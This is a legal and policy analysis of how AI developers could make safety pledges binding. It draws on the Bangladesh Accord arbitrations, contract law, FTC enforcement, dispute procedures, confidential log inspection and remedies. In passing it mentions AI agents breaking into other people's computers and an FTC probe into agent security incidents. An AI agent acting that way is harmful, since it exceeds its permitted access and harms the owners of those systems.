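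The unions held half the seats on the steering committee and helped with safety training. An independent Safety Inspector ran the inspections and published the reports, and the committee could not interfere without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. If an inspection found a severe and imminent danger, the inspector had to warn the factory and the unions immediately and direct a repair plan, without waiting for anyone to bring a dispute.

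The factories were not parties to the contract, so the brands had to discipline them. The inspector could publicly name a factory that was slow to make repairs. If the factory still refused to take part, each brand it supplied had to notify it, then warn it, and finally stop buying from it. Every signatory had this duty, so a factory that kept refusing stood to lose its business with all the signatories it supplied.

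### From complaint to award

A dispute between signatories went through these steps:

1. A union or brand files a complaint with the steering committee. Workers can report hazards to the inspector in confidence, but they can't start a dispute themselves.
2. The committee, with three union members, three brand members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, decides by majority vote within 21 days.
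3. If it finds a violation, it allows time to correct it.
4. Either side can take the matter to arbitration within 60 days of the decision, and the arbitrators' award is final.
5. Courts in the losing party's home country can enforce the award, where applicable under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitral awards.

Only an arbitration award seemed to qualify for enforcement under the treaty. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) warned that a party that had won before the committee might still need to go to arbitration to get an award a court would enforce.

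The clause also had serious gaps. It did not specify the governing law, the legal seat of the arbitration, or who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed, according to *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2020) by Levine, who was the tribunal's secretary, and Ambast. The clause relied on a model text for national legislation instead of a set of rules for running a case.

The two accused brands said these defects might make the clause unworkable, but agreed to fill most of the gaps for these disputes. B might be less willing to do this, because it could keep training while the parties argued about procedure.

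### The two cases

The unions IndustriALL and UNI began an arbitration against one brand on 8 July 2016 and against another on 11 October. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, administered both. The unions accused each brand of failing to make its suppliers finish repairs on time and of failing to agree terms that let the suppliers afford the work. They asked the tribunal to declare a breach of the Accord, order the brands to pay money for repairs into a protected account, and award hazard pay to workers.

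In both cases the steering committee had failed to agree on the merits. In the October case the three union members found that the charge had merit, and the three brand members found that it did not. The brands argued that the committee had therefore made no decision, so there was nothing to appeal. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) records that the tribunal rejected this argument. The tribunal reasoned that the clause did not say what form a decision must take, and that its 21-day limit did not suggest long written reasons were required. The committee had also investigated each charge and reported the outcome in writing.

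If the brands had won this point, their three representatives could have blocked any future case by voting together. A, B and C should state that a tied or late vote allows the complaint to go to arbitration. They need this rule even more than the garment industry did, because a committee of three rivals may have no neutral member.

The parties also disagreed about secrecy. The unions wanted to publish the brands' names and most of the documents, while the brands wanted even the existence of the cases kept secret. The tribunal decided that the public had a genuine interest in the agreement, which covered more than 1,600 factories and two million workers, but that the agreement protected information linking brands to factories. The tribunal therefore allowed publication of basic facts and redacted orders, and kept the brands anonymous.

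The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 4* (2017) sets out the detailed rules. Hearings were to be private. A party could give confidential material to a regulator that asked for it, but only after giving the other parties seven days' notice. Developers could copy the redaction procedure, but they should drop the notice period when the evidence suggests an urgent danger.

Neither case reached a hearing on whether the brand had broken its promises. The tribunal had ordered documents to be produced by 21 November 2017, and two days later the parties to the July case told it they had suspended the proceedings. They announced a settlement on 15 December. The brand in the October case settled on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their reply, according to the unions' lawyers at Covington (2018). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that disclosure and the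 hearing scheduled for March put pressure on the brands. B would probably feel even more pressure to settle if a tribunal ordered it to produce its training records.

The terms of the July settlement are mostly secret, but Dunning reports that the brand agreed to ensure repairs at its suppliers. According to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018), the brand in the October case would pay 2 million dollars towards repairs at more than 150 factories and 300,000 dollars to the unions' support fund. The repair money comes to at most about 13,000 dollars per factory. IndustriALL later announced that both brands had met all their terms.

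### What the cases cost

The July case took 17 months to settle and the October case 15. Appointing the full tribunal took until February 2017, almost seven months after the first claim. After settling, the brands took until June 2018 to complete what they had promised. At that pace, the short pause that Amodei suggested to Congress would have ended before the arbitrators were in place.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) shows an initial deposit of 150,000 euros for each case. Each side paid half, so the unions paid 150,000 euros for the two cases. The deposits covered only the tribunal and the administration, and the final accounts were to go only to the parties. The arbitrators and the institution had agreed to discounted rates, and the unions' lawyers worked without charge, as The Independent (Bangladesh) (2018) reported. A claimant without discounted rates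 and free lawyers would need far more money.

Global Labor Justice's *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020) called the procedure "overly expensive, time consuming and less-than-transparent in practice" and proposed simpler clauses for later agreements.

### Did arbitration get the factories repaired?

By April 2018 the programme had inspected 1,620 factories and found 134,489 hazards, about half of them electrical. Dunning reports that factories had on average corrected 84 per cent of their hazards, including repairs that inspectors had yet to verify.

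The settlements can explain very little of this progress. They covered only two of the 220 brands, and those two had until 30 April, after the date of these figures, to meet certain conditions. The knowledge that unions could bring a claim may have influenced every brand from the start, but published inspections, help with costs and the threat of losing customers were also at work. A comparison with the Alliance, which had no arbitration, would not by itself show whether arbitration made a difference, because brands chose which scheme to join. The same problem complicates the studies of Responsible Care.

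### The dispute over staying in Bangladesh

As the five-year 2013 contract neared its end, the unions and brands prepared a successor, which about 176 of the original companies had signed by June 2018. Factory owners and the government resisted, although a monitoring committee that included both had found in May that the national regulator was not ready to take over. The commerce minister said Bangladesh no longer needed the Accord or the Alliance. A legal challenge reached the High Court, which let the work continue until December while the case was pending.

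In May 2019 the steering committee and the factory owners' association agreed to create a national body, the RMG Sustainability Council, to continue the safety work. IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* describes this handover and the International Accord that followed in 2021.

The unions could enforce an award against a European retailer in its home courts, but that would not get engineers into a factory in Dhaka if the government kept them out. AI evaluators could face the same difficulty. A government that regards a developer's models as a security matter could bar evaluators from the building, even if the developer had agreed with its rivals to admit them.

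### How the arbitration terms changed

The 2018 agreement filled most of the gaps that had caused trouble. It specified Dutch law, The Hague as the seat, the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator, and the latest arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission. The 2021 International Accord added an "optional streamlined arbitration process", according to The Fashion Law. An optional procedure saves less time if both sides must agree to it after a dispute starts, because a party that benefits from delay will refuse.

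In November 2023 brands and unions renewed the agreement for three years, with an automatic extension of another three (International Accord, 2023). It is still legally binding. A common framework now covers programmes in several countries, with the specific terms for each in an addendum (Just Style, *New framework agreement agreed by International Accord signatories*). A claimant may therefore have to rely on both the framework and the relevant addendum to prove a breach.

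Lawyers also began writing general arbitration rules for disputes of this kind. A drafting team formed in 2017 produced the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which were launched in December 2019 and adapt UNCITRAL's 2013 rules. An early consultation drew more than 120 responses, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Business and Human Rights Disputes* (2019). Levine and Ambast cite a 2018 report from the project that discussed making openness the default while letting the tribunal protect sensitive information about businesses and victims. The report also called for more thought about claims that involve many people at once.

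A, B and C could probably adopt the Hague Rules. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Launch of the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* notes that a dispute does not have to be classed as a human rights matter for the rules to apply. But the rules only help parties that have agreed to arbitrate, and BCLP's *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* says the most immediate hurdle is getting anyone to use them.

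### Who could bring claims against AI developers?

The Bangladesh Accord let brands bring claims against one another as well, but unions brought both known arbitrations. Brands had little to gain from exposing a competitor whose suppliers were late with repairs, especially if their own were late too. The unions had a better reason to act because they represented the workers whose lives were at risk in unsafe factories. Like the brands, A, B and C could stay silent about one another's breaches, or complain only when a rival is about to overtake them.

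Dunning considers this "relatively well-funded" opponent one of the conditions that made the agreement work. He contrasts the agreement with TOVALOP, a voluntary scheme in which tanker owners promised to pay for cleaning up oil spills. TOVALOP covered half of the world's tanker tonnage in 1969 and 99 per cent in 1972. Its contract was for the benefit of outsiders, but it had no preventive inspections and no equivalent of the unions to enforce it. Compensation is better suited to visible oil spills than to secret AI training that has not yet hurt anyone.

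An evaluator would be the best informed claimant, particularly if it worked in B's offices, but B could call it biased once it sued, which would make its evidence less useful to the tribunal. It makes more sense to require evaluators to report suspected breaches and let somebody else decide whether to bring a claim.

Insurers have money and a financial reason to prevent accidents, and the nuclear industry's mutual insurer already charges more for poorly rated plants. But an insurer is concerned only with the losses it has agreed to cover. It can exclude catastrophes from the policy or raise B's premium, and either may be cheaper than a long arbitration. Insurers would be useful for checking compliance but are unlikely to represent the public.

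Civil-society groups come closest to the unions' independence from the industry. The Midas Project and PauseAI have found apparent breaches by reading what developers publish, but neither could make a developer answer before a tribunal. They lack access to training records, and unlike the unions, they don't represent an identifiable group of victims. A group might also bring weak claims to get attention.

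A workable agreement could make one or two such groups parties with the right to bring claims, and confidentially give them the evaluators' reports of suspected breaches. Developers would pay into a legal fund in advance, as the brands paid for inspections. An independent trustee would control the fund so that B could not cut off the money during a case. A quick preliminary review could reject baseless claims. An association of developers' employees could also bring claims, since its members might see a breach first, although they may also own shares in the company.

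AI developers would have to agree to all this, and they have little reason to invite claims against themselves. The brands agreed after people had found their labels in the rubble of Rana Plaza and a petition had gathered 900,000 signatures in under a month. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, then signed, which made it easier for others to follow. Large customers could apply similar pressure in AI by buying only from developers that accept an outside claimant. In Bangladesh, the brands that signed were the buyers, and the factories had to follow to keep their orders.

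## When a commitment binds in law and how a dispute is decided

The garment unions could take two brands to arbitration because the Bangladesh Accord was a contract. Before A, B and C argue about tribunals, they need to know whether a court would treat their agreement as a contract too.

### What makes a promise a contract

English and American courts normally look for three things:

1. Intention to be bound. The court asks how a reasonable observer would understand the parties' words and conduct, so B can't escape by proving that its chief executive privately regarded the deal as a gesture.
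2. Definite terms. The court has to be able to tell what each party promised and whether it kept the promise.
3. Consideration, which is something given in exchange for the promise. Another promise is enough, so A's promise to stop training can be the consideration for B's.

Courts usually presume that businesses intend their deals to be legally binding, but the parties can say otherwise. In the English case *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), carbon paper dealers had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement and that they pledged only their honour to it. The House of Lords held that the arrangement was not legally binding, but it enforced individual orders that one firm had placed and another had accepted. Trump's phrase "morally binding" describes much the same kind of commitment.

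A description of company policy may not be a promise. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* (1989), a parent company had written to a bank that its policy was to make sure its subsidiary could pay its debts. When the subsidiary collapsed, the parent refused to pay. The Court of Appeal sided with the parent because the letter described its policy at the time without promising to keep it. Many developers' safety frameworks are written in the same style.

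Consideration is hard to find when a company makes a pledge to the public, because the public gives nothing in return. In English law, the company can avoid this problem by making the pledge in a deed, a formal document that binds its maker without any exchange. American courts sometimes compensate a person who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result. If A paused its training because B had promised to pause too, A could try this argument but would struggle to show that relying on a document labelled voluntary was reasonable.

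### A pledge worded with "should"

Suppose the three developers sign a page that reads: "Developers should stop training a model that passes the cyber checkpoint until an evaluator certifies its safeguards." A's claim would probably fail. "Should" normally expresses a recommendation, and a lawyer who wanted to create a duty would write "shall" or "must". A court would read the whole page, but nothing else on it helps A. The sentence doesn't specify the test or the evaluator, and it doesn't make one developer's promise depend on the others'.

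The White House Accord has the same problems. It is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, according to AI Central, a commentator's newsletter. Its last lines say that the companies are committed, but a court would have trouble deciding whether a company's controls were "robust", and each company promises to supervise itself whatever the others do. AI Central also says that every signatory already operates the four layers of control. A promise to continue a voluntary practice could still form part of a contract, because the company gives up its freedom to stop.

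The developers could turn their page into a contract by writing "shall", naming the test and the evaluator, and stating that each developer makes its promises in return for the others'. They could instead keep the safety rule as a pledge and make only the dispute clause legally binding, as companies often do with the confidentiality clause in a preliminary deal. A tribunal could then declare whether B had done what it pledged. A ruling against B would harm only its reputation, and a foreign court might not recognise the ruling, because the main treaty on arbitration covers disputes about a "defined legal relationship", which a pledge may not create.

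Informal promises between founders can lead to lawsuits years later. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had broken a promise to remain a non-profit. In a ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that emails from 2015 to 2019 did not form an express contract, but she let Musk argue that the parties' conduct implied one.

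Musk then lost because he had sued too late. An advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had missed the three-year limit for bringing a claim, and the judge accepted its finding (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, note that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission. A developer that suspects a breach but waits to see whether it matters may lose its claim in the same way.

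### Promises to negotiate later

Organisations that can't agree on a safety rule today may promise to negotiate one when the danger is closer. Whether such a promise binds them depends heavily on the governing law.

The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). Mr and Mrs Miles agreed in principle to sell their photographic processing business and its premises to the Walford brothers for £2 million. They also promised to stop dealing with other buyers if the brothers' bank confirmed that it would finance the purchase. The bank confirmed this, but the couple sold to another buyer at the same price. The brothers, who valued the business and premises at about £3 million, sued for the difference.

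They lost. Lord Ackner reasoned that a negotiator may pursue its own interests and threaten to withdraw, so a court can't tell when the negotiator has a proper reason to withdraw. A promise not to negotiate with anyone else can be enforceable if it lasts for a fixed period and the other side gives something in return, but the promise in this case had no end date.

An English court would therefore probably not enforce a clause in which A, B and C agree to "negotiate a pause in good faith". They would do better to promise that none of them will continue training the disputed model for 30 days after a notice. Like the exclusivity promise that Lord Ackner was willing to accept, this promise specifies what a party must not do and for how long.

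Mills and Loveridge argue in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles* that the reasoning in that case was faulty and that later decisions on mediation undermine it. Courts elsewhere have gone further. In 2009 the New South Wales Court of Appeal enforced a clause requiring the parties to a railway contract to negotiate their disputes in good faith.

Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, enforces an express promise to negotiate in good faith. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms That Express Obligation to Negotiate Agreement* (2013) describes the main case, *SIGA v PharmAthene*. SIGA was developing an antiviral drug and running short of money, and PharmAthene lent it some while the two discussed a merger. Both the loan agreement and the merger agreement provided that if the merger fell through, the companies would negotiate a licence in good faith in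 accordance with an attached term sheet. The sheet's footer read "Non Binding Terms".

SIGA's finances then improved, and it ended the merger. It demanded $100 million up front for the licence instead of the $6 million in the term sheet, and $235 million in later payments instead of $10 million. The court held that SIGA had broken its promise despite the footer, because the duty to negotiate came from the two signed agreements. The court added that a company is liable only if it proposes substantially different terms in bad faith.

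SIGA ultimately had to pay $113 million plus interest, according to JD Supra's *Agreements to Agree Can Be Broken*. The award for breaking the same promise might have been much smaller in New York, where the highest court has limited compensation to the money wasted on the negotiations.

A court in Delaware might therefore enforce a promise by A, B and C to negotiate a pause on terms they have already sketched. If they don't want this, they should write that the sketch creates no rights. OpenAI's Charter is further from a contract than SIGA's promise was, because it names no partner and sketches no terms for the future agreements it mentions. A rival that wanted to hold OpenAI to the Charter could not rely much on the Delaware case.

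### When a broken pledge misleads consumers

A pledge that isn't a contract can still have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, a consumer protection law that forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that a company that broke those commitments could face action under section 5, although the commitments had no enforcement terms.

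Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, deception has three elements:

1. The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The wording of a pledge matters less in FTC enforcement than in contract law. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* explains that the FTC considers implied claims as well as express ones and looks at the overall impression on an ordinary consumer. The agency has used this approach in hundreds of cases about vague privacy policies, most of which settled. Even if B persuaded a contract lawyer that "should" left it free to go on training, it might still have misled its customers if its advertising presented the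 pledge as a guarantee.

The third element is harder to establish. The FTC treats safety claims as material, but it usually means the buyer's own safety. B's secret training mostly endangers other people, and B could argue that nobody chose its chatbot because of a training rule. Business customers who bought the model because B promised strict controls would be better evidence. A company that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it is also much harder to accuse of deception than one that breaks the pledge while keeping it on its website.

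The FTC can also call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, once took a narrow view of this power. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented two years earlier from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. A developer whose own agents break into someone's computers is in a weaker position than Rytr was.

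The FTC usually starts a section 5 case by demanding documents and testimony. If its staff find a violation, the company may accept a consent order without admitting fault, or the FTC can take the case to its own judge or a federal court. A typical consent order lasts 20 years, forbids further misrepresentation and often requires a compliance programme with regular outside assessments. A first deception usually brings no fine, but each violation of an order can cost the company more than $50,000. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken the order.

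Such an order could make B tell the truth about its training without making it stop the training. A can't bring a section 5 case itself, but it could sue B for false advertising under a separate federal statute, the Lanham Act, if B made the claim in commercial promotion and the claim lost A customers or harmed its reputation.

### The FTC investigation of AI companies

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, in a probe that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the probe also covers METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic and OpenAI used to analyse incidents with their agents.

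On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC's spokesperson gave no details. By 4 November the agency had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had not given a date for the testimony.

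The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC will compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But the investigation grew out of incidents with AI agents, and there is no sign that the FTC is treating the White House Accord as a promise to consumers. The FTC's attention to METR also matters for A, B and C, because a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator won't necessarily keep the evaluator's files from a regulator.

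### A dispute ladder for A, B and C

If A, B and C do sign a contract, they can arrange their dispute procedures in steps, starting with the cheapest. The deadlines here are illustrative, and day 1 is the day A accuses B of training past the checkpoint.

| Step | What it decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and access to logs | An evaluator reports whether B kept training, without ruling on breach | Days 1–5 |
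| Expert determination | Whether the test followed the agreed method and the model passed the checkpoint | Days 6–26 |
| Mediation with a deadline | Nothing, unless the parties settle | Days 27–40 |
| Arbitration | Whether B broke the agreement, and what follows | Days 41–130 |
| Emergency arbitrator | Whether B must halt training temporarily | At any time after notice, with an order within about 15 days |

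A's notice would identify the model, the date and the clause, and B would have to keep its records from the moment it received the notice. The evaluator would then read the computing logs. If they showed that B had stopped in time, the case would end within a week and B would be cleared.

If B did keep training, the expert examines the test. Unless the parties settle first, the arbitrators decide whether a faulty result still obliged B to stop, because that is a question about the contract.

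The full series of steps takes 130 days, which is longer than the pause Amodei suggested to Congress. Running the mediation alongside the expert's work would save two weeks, but the parties may bargain more sensibly once they know whether the test was sound. The emergency arbitrator therefore has to order the halt, because that arbitrator doesn't have to wait for the other steps.

Ninety days is ambitious for the arbitration itself, since the first Bangladesh case took longer than that just to form a tribunal. The Singapore International Arbitration Centre introduced a streamlined procedure in 2025 that aims for an award within three months of the tribunal's formation. A, B and C could avoid most of the delay in forming a tribunal by choosing a standing list of arbitrators when they sign.

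The parties also need a rule for appointing arbitrators that works when there are three of them. If A and C both accuse B and each side chooses one arbitrator, A and C have to share a choice, though their interests may differ. In *Dutco* (1992), France's highest civil court held that parties must have equal influence over the choice of tribunal and can't give up this right before a dispute arises. A safer rule lets the arbitration institution appoint all the arbitrators if the parties can't agree.

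### How final is the expert's answer?

If the parties agreed to accept an expert's answer, English courts will generally hold them to it even if the expert made an honest mistake. The courts will not do so if the expert answered a different question or used the wrong method. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), a contract for gasoil named the method for measuring its density, but the inspector used a newer, more precise one. The Court of Appeal held that the result didn't bind the parties, because the inspector had departed from their instructions.

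An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake by replacing an outdated test with a better one, so the contract should name the version of the test and say who may update it. The contract could instead let the expert choose the best current method, but B would then be less certain about where the checkpoint lies.

An expert's answer is harder to enforce than an arbitrator's award. If B ignored it, A would have to ask the arbitrators or a court to find that B had broken its promise to accept the answer. American courts may also treat an expert with wide powers as an arbitrator, so the clause should specify whether the specialist is acting as an expert or an arbitrator.

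### When a court will make parties mediate

After *Walford*, it seemed doubtful that English courts would enforce a promise to mediate, since mediation is assisted negotiation. *Cable and Wireless v IBM* (2002) showed how to write an enforceable one. IBM supplied computer services to Cable and Wireless, a telephone company, and the two disagreed about a clause for benchmarking IBM's charges against the market. Their contract required them to try in good faith to settle disputes through a procedure recommended by the Centre for Dispute Resolution, a London mediation body. Cable and Wireless went to court without trying that procedure.

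Mr Justice Colman put the case on hold until the companies had tried the procedure, though neither had to settle. The centre had a published method, so a court could check whether each side had helped to choose a mediator, presented its case and taken part. A duty simply to negotiate in good faith has no such steps for a court to check.

In *Holloway v Chancery Mead* (2007), another English judge set out three requirements for a mediation clause to be binding. The process must be able to go ahead without further agreement between the parties. The clause must also provide a way of choosing and paying the mediator, and it must at least outline the process. A mediation clause in an insurance policy failed in *Sulamérica v Enesa* (2012), partly because it named neither a process nor a provider.

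The clause for A, B and C should name a mediation provider and its rules, let the provider choose the mediator if the parties can't agree on one within two days, and end the mediation automatically on day 40. Without that deadline, B could prolong the mediation for as long as delay suited it. The clause should also allow any party to go to the emergency arbitrator despite the duty to mediate.

### What "binding mediation" means in law

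In *Bowers v Raymond J. Lucia Companies* (2012), a California appeal court enforced an agreement to use "binding mediation", a term some lawyers regard as a contradiction. The parties had settled earlier litigation by agreeing to mediate for a day. If they failed to agree on an amount, the mediator would choose between the claimants' last demand and the defendants' last offer, within a range from $100,000 to $5 million. The mediation failed and the mediator chose $5 million.

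The defendants argued that the agreement was too uncertain to enforce. The court disagreed because the parties had spelled out what the mediator would do and had understood it when they agreed. Six years earlier, in *Lindsay v Lewandowski*, another California court had refused to enforce a settlement that used the same label without making clear what procedure the parties meant.

The label therefore gives A, B and C very little protection. They should write down when the mediation ends, what the mediator may then decide, whether the mediator may use what the parties said in private, and whether anyone can appeal. If they want an arbitration award, they should call the second stage arbitration.

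The standard objection is that people hide facts from a mediator who may later judge them. If B did admit privately that its engineers had doubts about the safeguards, the admission could influence the ruling even if the mediator tried to forget it, and A would have no chance to respond. In *Glencot v Ben Barrett* (2001), an English judge declined to enforce a construction adjudicator's decision without a trial, because the adjudicator had first acted as mediator and might have appeared biased.

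Lawyers have several answers to this:

- A different person decides the case if the mediation fails, which costs some time.
- The third party seals a ruling before the mediation begins, as in the role-playing experiment on arbitration followed by mediation.
- Either side can reject the mediator as arbitrator once the talks have failed. B could use this right to cause delay unless a replacement is ready.
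- The mediator holds no private meetings, so both sides hear everything, but B will then say less.
- The mediator must disclose any important confidential information before becoming the arbitrator. Singapore and Hong Kong have this rule in their arbitration statutes.

The disclosure rule is fair to A, but it would worsen B's secrecy problem, since anything important that B told the mediator could go straight to its rival. This is another reason to use a separate arbitrator in the ladder.

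### A temporary halt

In the past, nobody could give orders in an arbitration until the tribunal existed. Many institutions now appoint an emergency arbitrator for this period. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, the emergency arbitrator normally makes an order within 15 days of receiving the file. Singapore's 2025 rules also let a party request a preliminary order before the other side has been told. The arbitrator must decide on that request within a day of being appointed, and the other side then gets a prompt hearing.

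A would have to show that it had a plausible case and that serious harm would happen before a full tribunal could act. The evaluator's report on the logs would help show that the case was plausible. The arbitrator might then order B to stop training for 30 days, after which the order would lapse unless the full tribunal extended it. The arbitrator could also require A to put up security for B's losses, which would discourage A from using the procedure merely to slow a competitor.

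Microsoft used emergency arbitration against Yahoo in 2013. Yahoo had suspended the transfer of its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system, although its contract with Microsoft required the change. An emergency arbitrator ordered Yahoo to go ahead, and a federal court in New York confirmed the award that October.

Courts elsewhere may treat such an order as too provisional to enforce. Singapore and Hong Kong have passed laws that deal with this, as has England in its Arbitration Act 2025. A, B and C should choose a legal seat with such a law and also keep the right to ask a court for an urgent order.

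### Enforcement in other countries

The New York Convention of 1958 is the main reason to make arbitration the final step in resolving a dispute. It requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitral awards and lets them refuse only on limited grounds. They can refuse, for example, if the parties never validly agreed to arbitrate, the losing side had no fair chance to present its case, the tribunal exceeded its powers, or the award conflicts with basic public policy. A court can't refuse just because it thinks the tribunal got the facts wrong.

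The newer Singapore Convention, which the United Nations adopted in 2018, does something similar for mediated settlements of international commercial disputes. Far fewer countries have joined it. The last column of the table gives the position in early 2025.

| | New York Convention | Singapore Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What it enforces | Arbitral awards | Mediated settlements |
| United States | Party | Signed in 2019, not ratified |
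| China | Party | Signed in 2019, not ratified |
| United Kingdom | Party | Signed in 2023, not ratified |
| European Union | All member states are parties | Neither the Union nor its members had signed |
| Singapore and Japan | Parties | Parties |

A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty doesn't yet have to apply it. A settlement between an American and a British developer would therefore be an ordinary contract in both countries, and if one developer broke it, the other would have to sue.

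The Singapore Convention defines a mediator as someone without authority to impose a solution, so it would not cover a mediator's ruling in binding mediation. B could argue that it also does not cover a settlement reached under the threat of such a ruling.

The parties can avoid most of these difficulties by starting the arbitration first and suspending it while they mediate. If they settle, they ask the tribunal to record the terms as an award, which may then be enforceable under the New York Convention. Singapore's arbitration and mediation centres offer a ready-made procedure for this. Appointing the tribunal before the settlement is important, because some courts may doubt that a tribunal appointed afterwards had any dispute to decide.

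If A, B and C are all American companies, the convention may not apply to their agreement. American law excludes relationships solely between its own citizens unless there is a reasonable connection with another country, such as property or performance abroad. The companies could still enforce an award in the United States under the Federal Arbitration Act. Data centres or subsidiaries abroad might provide the foreign connection, so the contract should mention them if they matter.

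### Evidence that B cannot show A

A confidentiality ring is the usual way to handle evidence as secret as B's logs and model. Only named people, typically outside lawyers and independent experts, may read the sensitive documents, and they promise not to pass on the contents. A's own engineers and managers stay outside the ring. This works less well in a small field, because an expert who studies B's training methods this year may take that knowledge to a job at A next year. The parties could forbid such moves for a fixed period, but that would leave them fewer experts to choose from.

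Using a neutral expert can mean that even fewer people see the secrets. The arbitration rules of the World Intellectual Property Organization allow a tribunal, in exceptional cases, to appoint a confidentiality adviser, who can examine the material and report on specific questions without showing it to the other party or even to the tribunal. In B's case the questions could be narrow, such as whether training continued after a certain date and how much computing power B used.

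In 2024 JAMS, an American arbitration provider, issued rules for AI disputes that include a standard protective order. If a party asks to inspect an AI system, the owner makes the models, software and training data available to experts in a secure environment that the owner sets up. The experts can't take the material away. These rules suit B's case well, but like any arbitration rules, they apply only if the parties adopt them.

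There is a limit to how much a tribunal can keep from A. If it rules against A based on a report that A's representatives never had a chance to challenge, A could argue that it was unable to present its case, which is a ground for refusing enforcement under the New York Convention. So A's outside lawyer and expert should at least see the neutral's method and be able to ask questions. All three developers should accept this arrangement when they sign, before they know who will be accused.

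The records in a secure room may also be incomplete, because B controls the room and could delete an embarrassing log before the experts arrive. To make this harder, B could give an evaluator a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs every day. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing about the contents. An expert could later compare the logs with the stored codes. B could still leave a training run out of the logs from the start, so an embedded evaluator should occasionally check them against the electricity and computing time that B's data centres used.

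## Remedies and exit in law

Suppose B's logs are complete and the tribunal finds that B trained its model for 45 days past the checkpoint without certified safeguards. The finding alone does not change what happens in B's data centres, so the contract should list what the tribunal may order next, from a corrective plan to expulsion.

### Correction and publication

A corrective plan best serves the purpose of a safety agreement. B might have ten days to propose how it will get its safeguards certified and prevent the same failure, and an evaluator would check the plan and then the work. The plan should also address the lead B gained. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the tribunal could make B return to the last copy from before the breach and repeat the later training only after certification. B would keep whatever its engineers learned in those 45 days, but it would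 lose the computing time and probably much of the lead.

A can publish the finding that B broke the agreement, which costs little and can accompany any other remedy. The contract has to permit this expressly, because arbitration is often confidential, and in England this is so even when the contract doesn't mention confidentiality. Without that permission, A might breach its own duties by publishing. Publication puts pressure on B only if its customers, recruits or regulators care about the breach.

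### Why damages fit badly

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put A in the position it would have been in if B had kept its promise. A has to prove that the breach caused a loss and how large the loss was.

Suppose A's profits fall $60 million below forecast after B releases its model. B will attribute the shortfall to its own lower prices, C's release of a good model, and A's optimistic forecast. To isolate the effect of 45 days of training, the tribunal would have to imagine a market in which B's model arrived later or was slightly worse. Many commercial contracts also exclude claims for lost profits, and if A's lawyers copied that standard clause, A could not claim its main loss.

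Compensating A also doesn't address the danger to the public. A can't normally recover damages for a risk to other people, and if no accident happens, there may be no loss to measure. If an accident does happen, the victims would have to bring their own claims against B, probably for negligence.

A tribunal could instead base its award on what B gained. In 2000 the House of Lords made George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, give up money that his publisher still owed him for his memoirs, even though the book had caused the government no financial loss. But the judges treated the remedy as exceptional, so A shouldn't rely on it.

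### Agreed sums in American law

Businesses often avoid these problems by fixing the sum in advance in a liquidated damages clause. The International Franchise Association (2026) explains that American courts came to accept such clauses as an alternative to an unpredictable jury award. The courts still refused to enforce unreasonable sums and penalties.

Qualls (2016) describes a two-part test that almost every American jurisdiction uses. The harm from a breach must be difficult or impossible to estimate, and the agreed sum must be a reasonable estimate of it. These requirements are compatible because the parties get more leeway in their estimate when the harm is hard to estimate. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quotes the version in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. Under that version, courts compare the sum with the anticipated or actual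 loss and consider how hard the loss is to prove.

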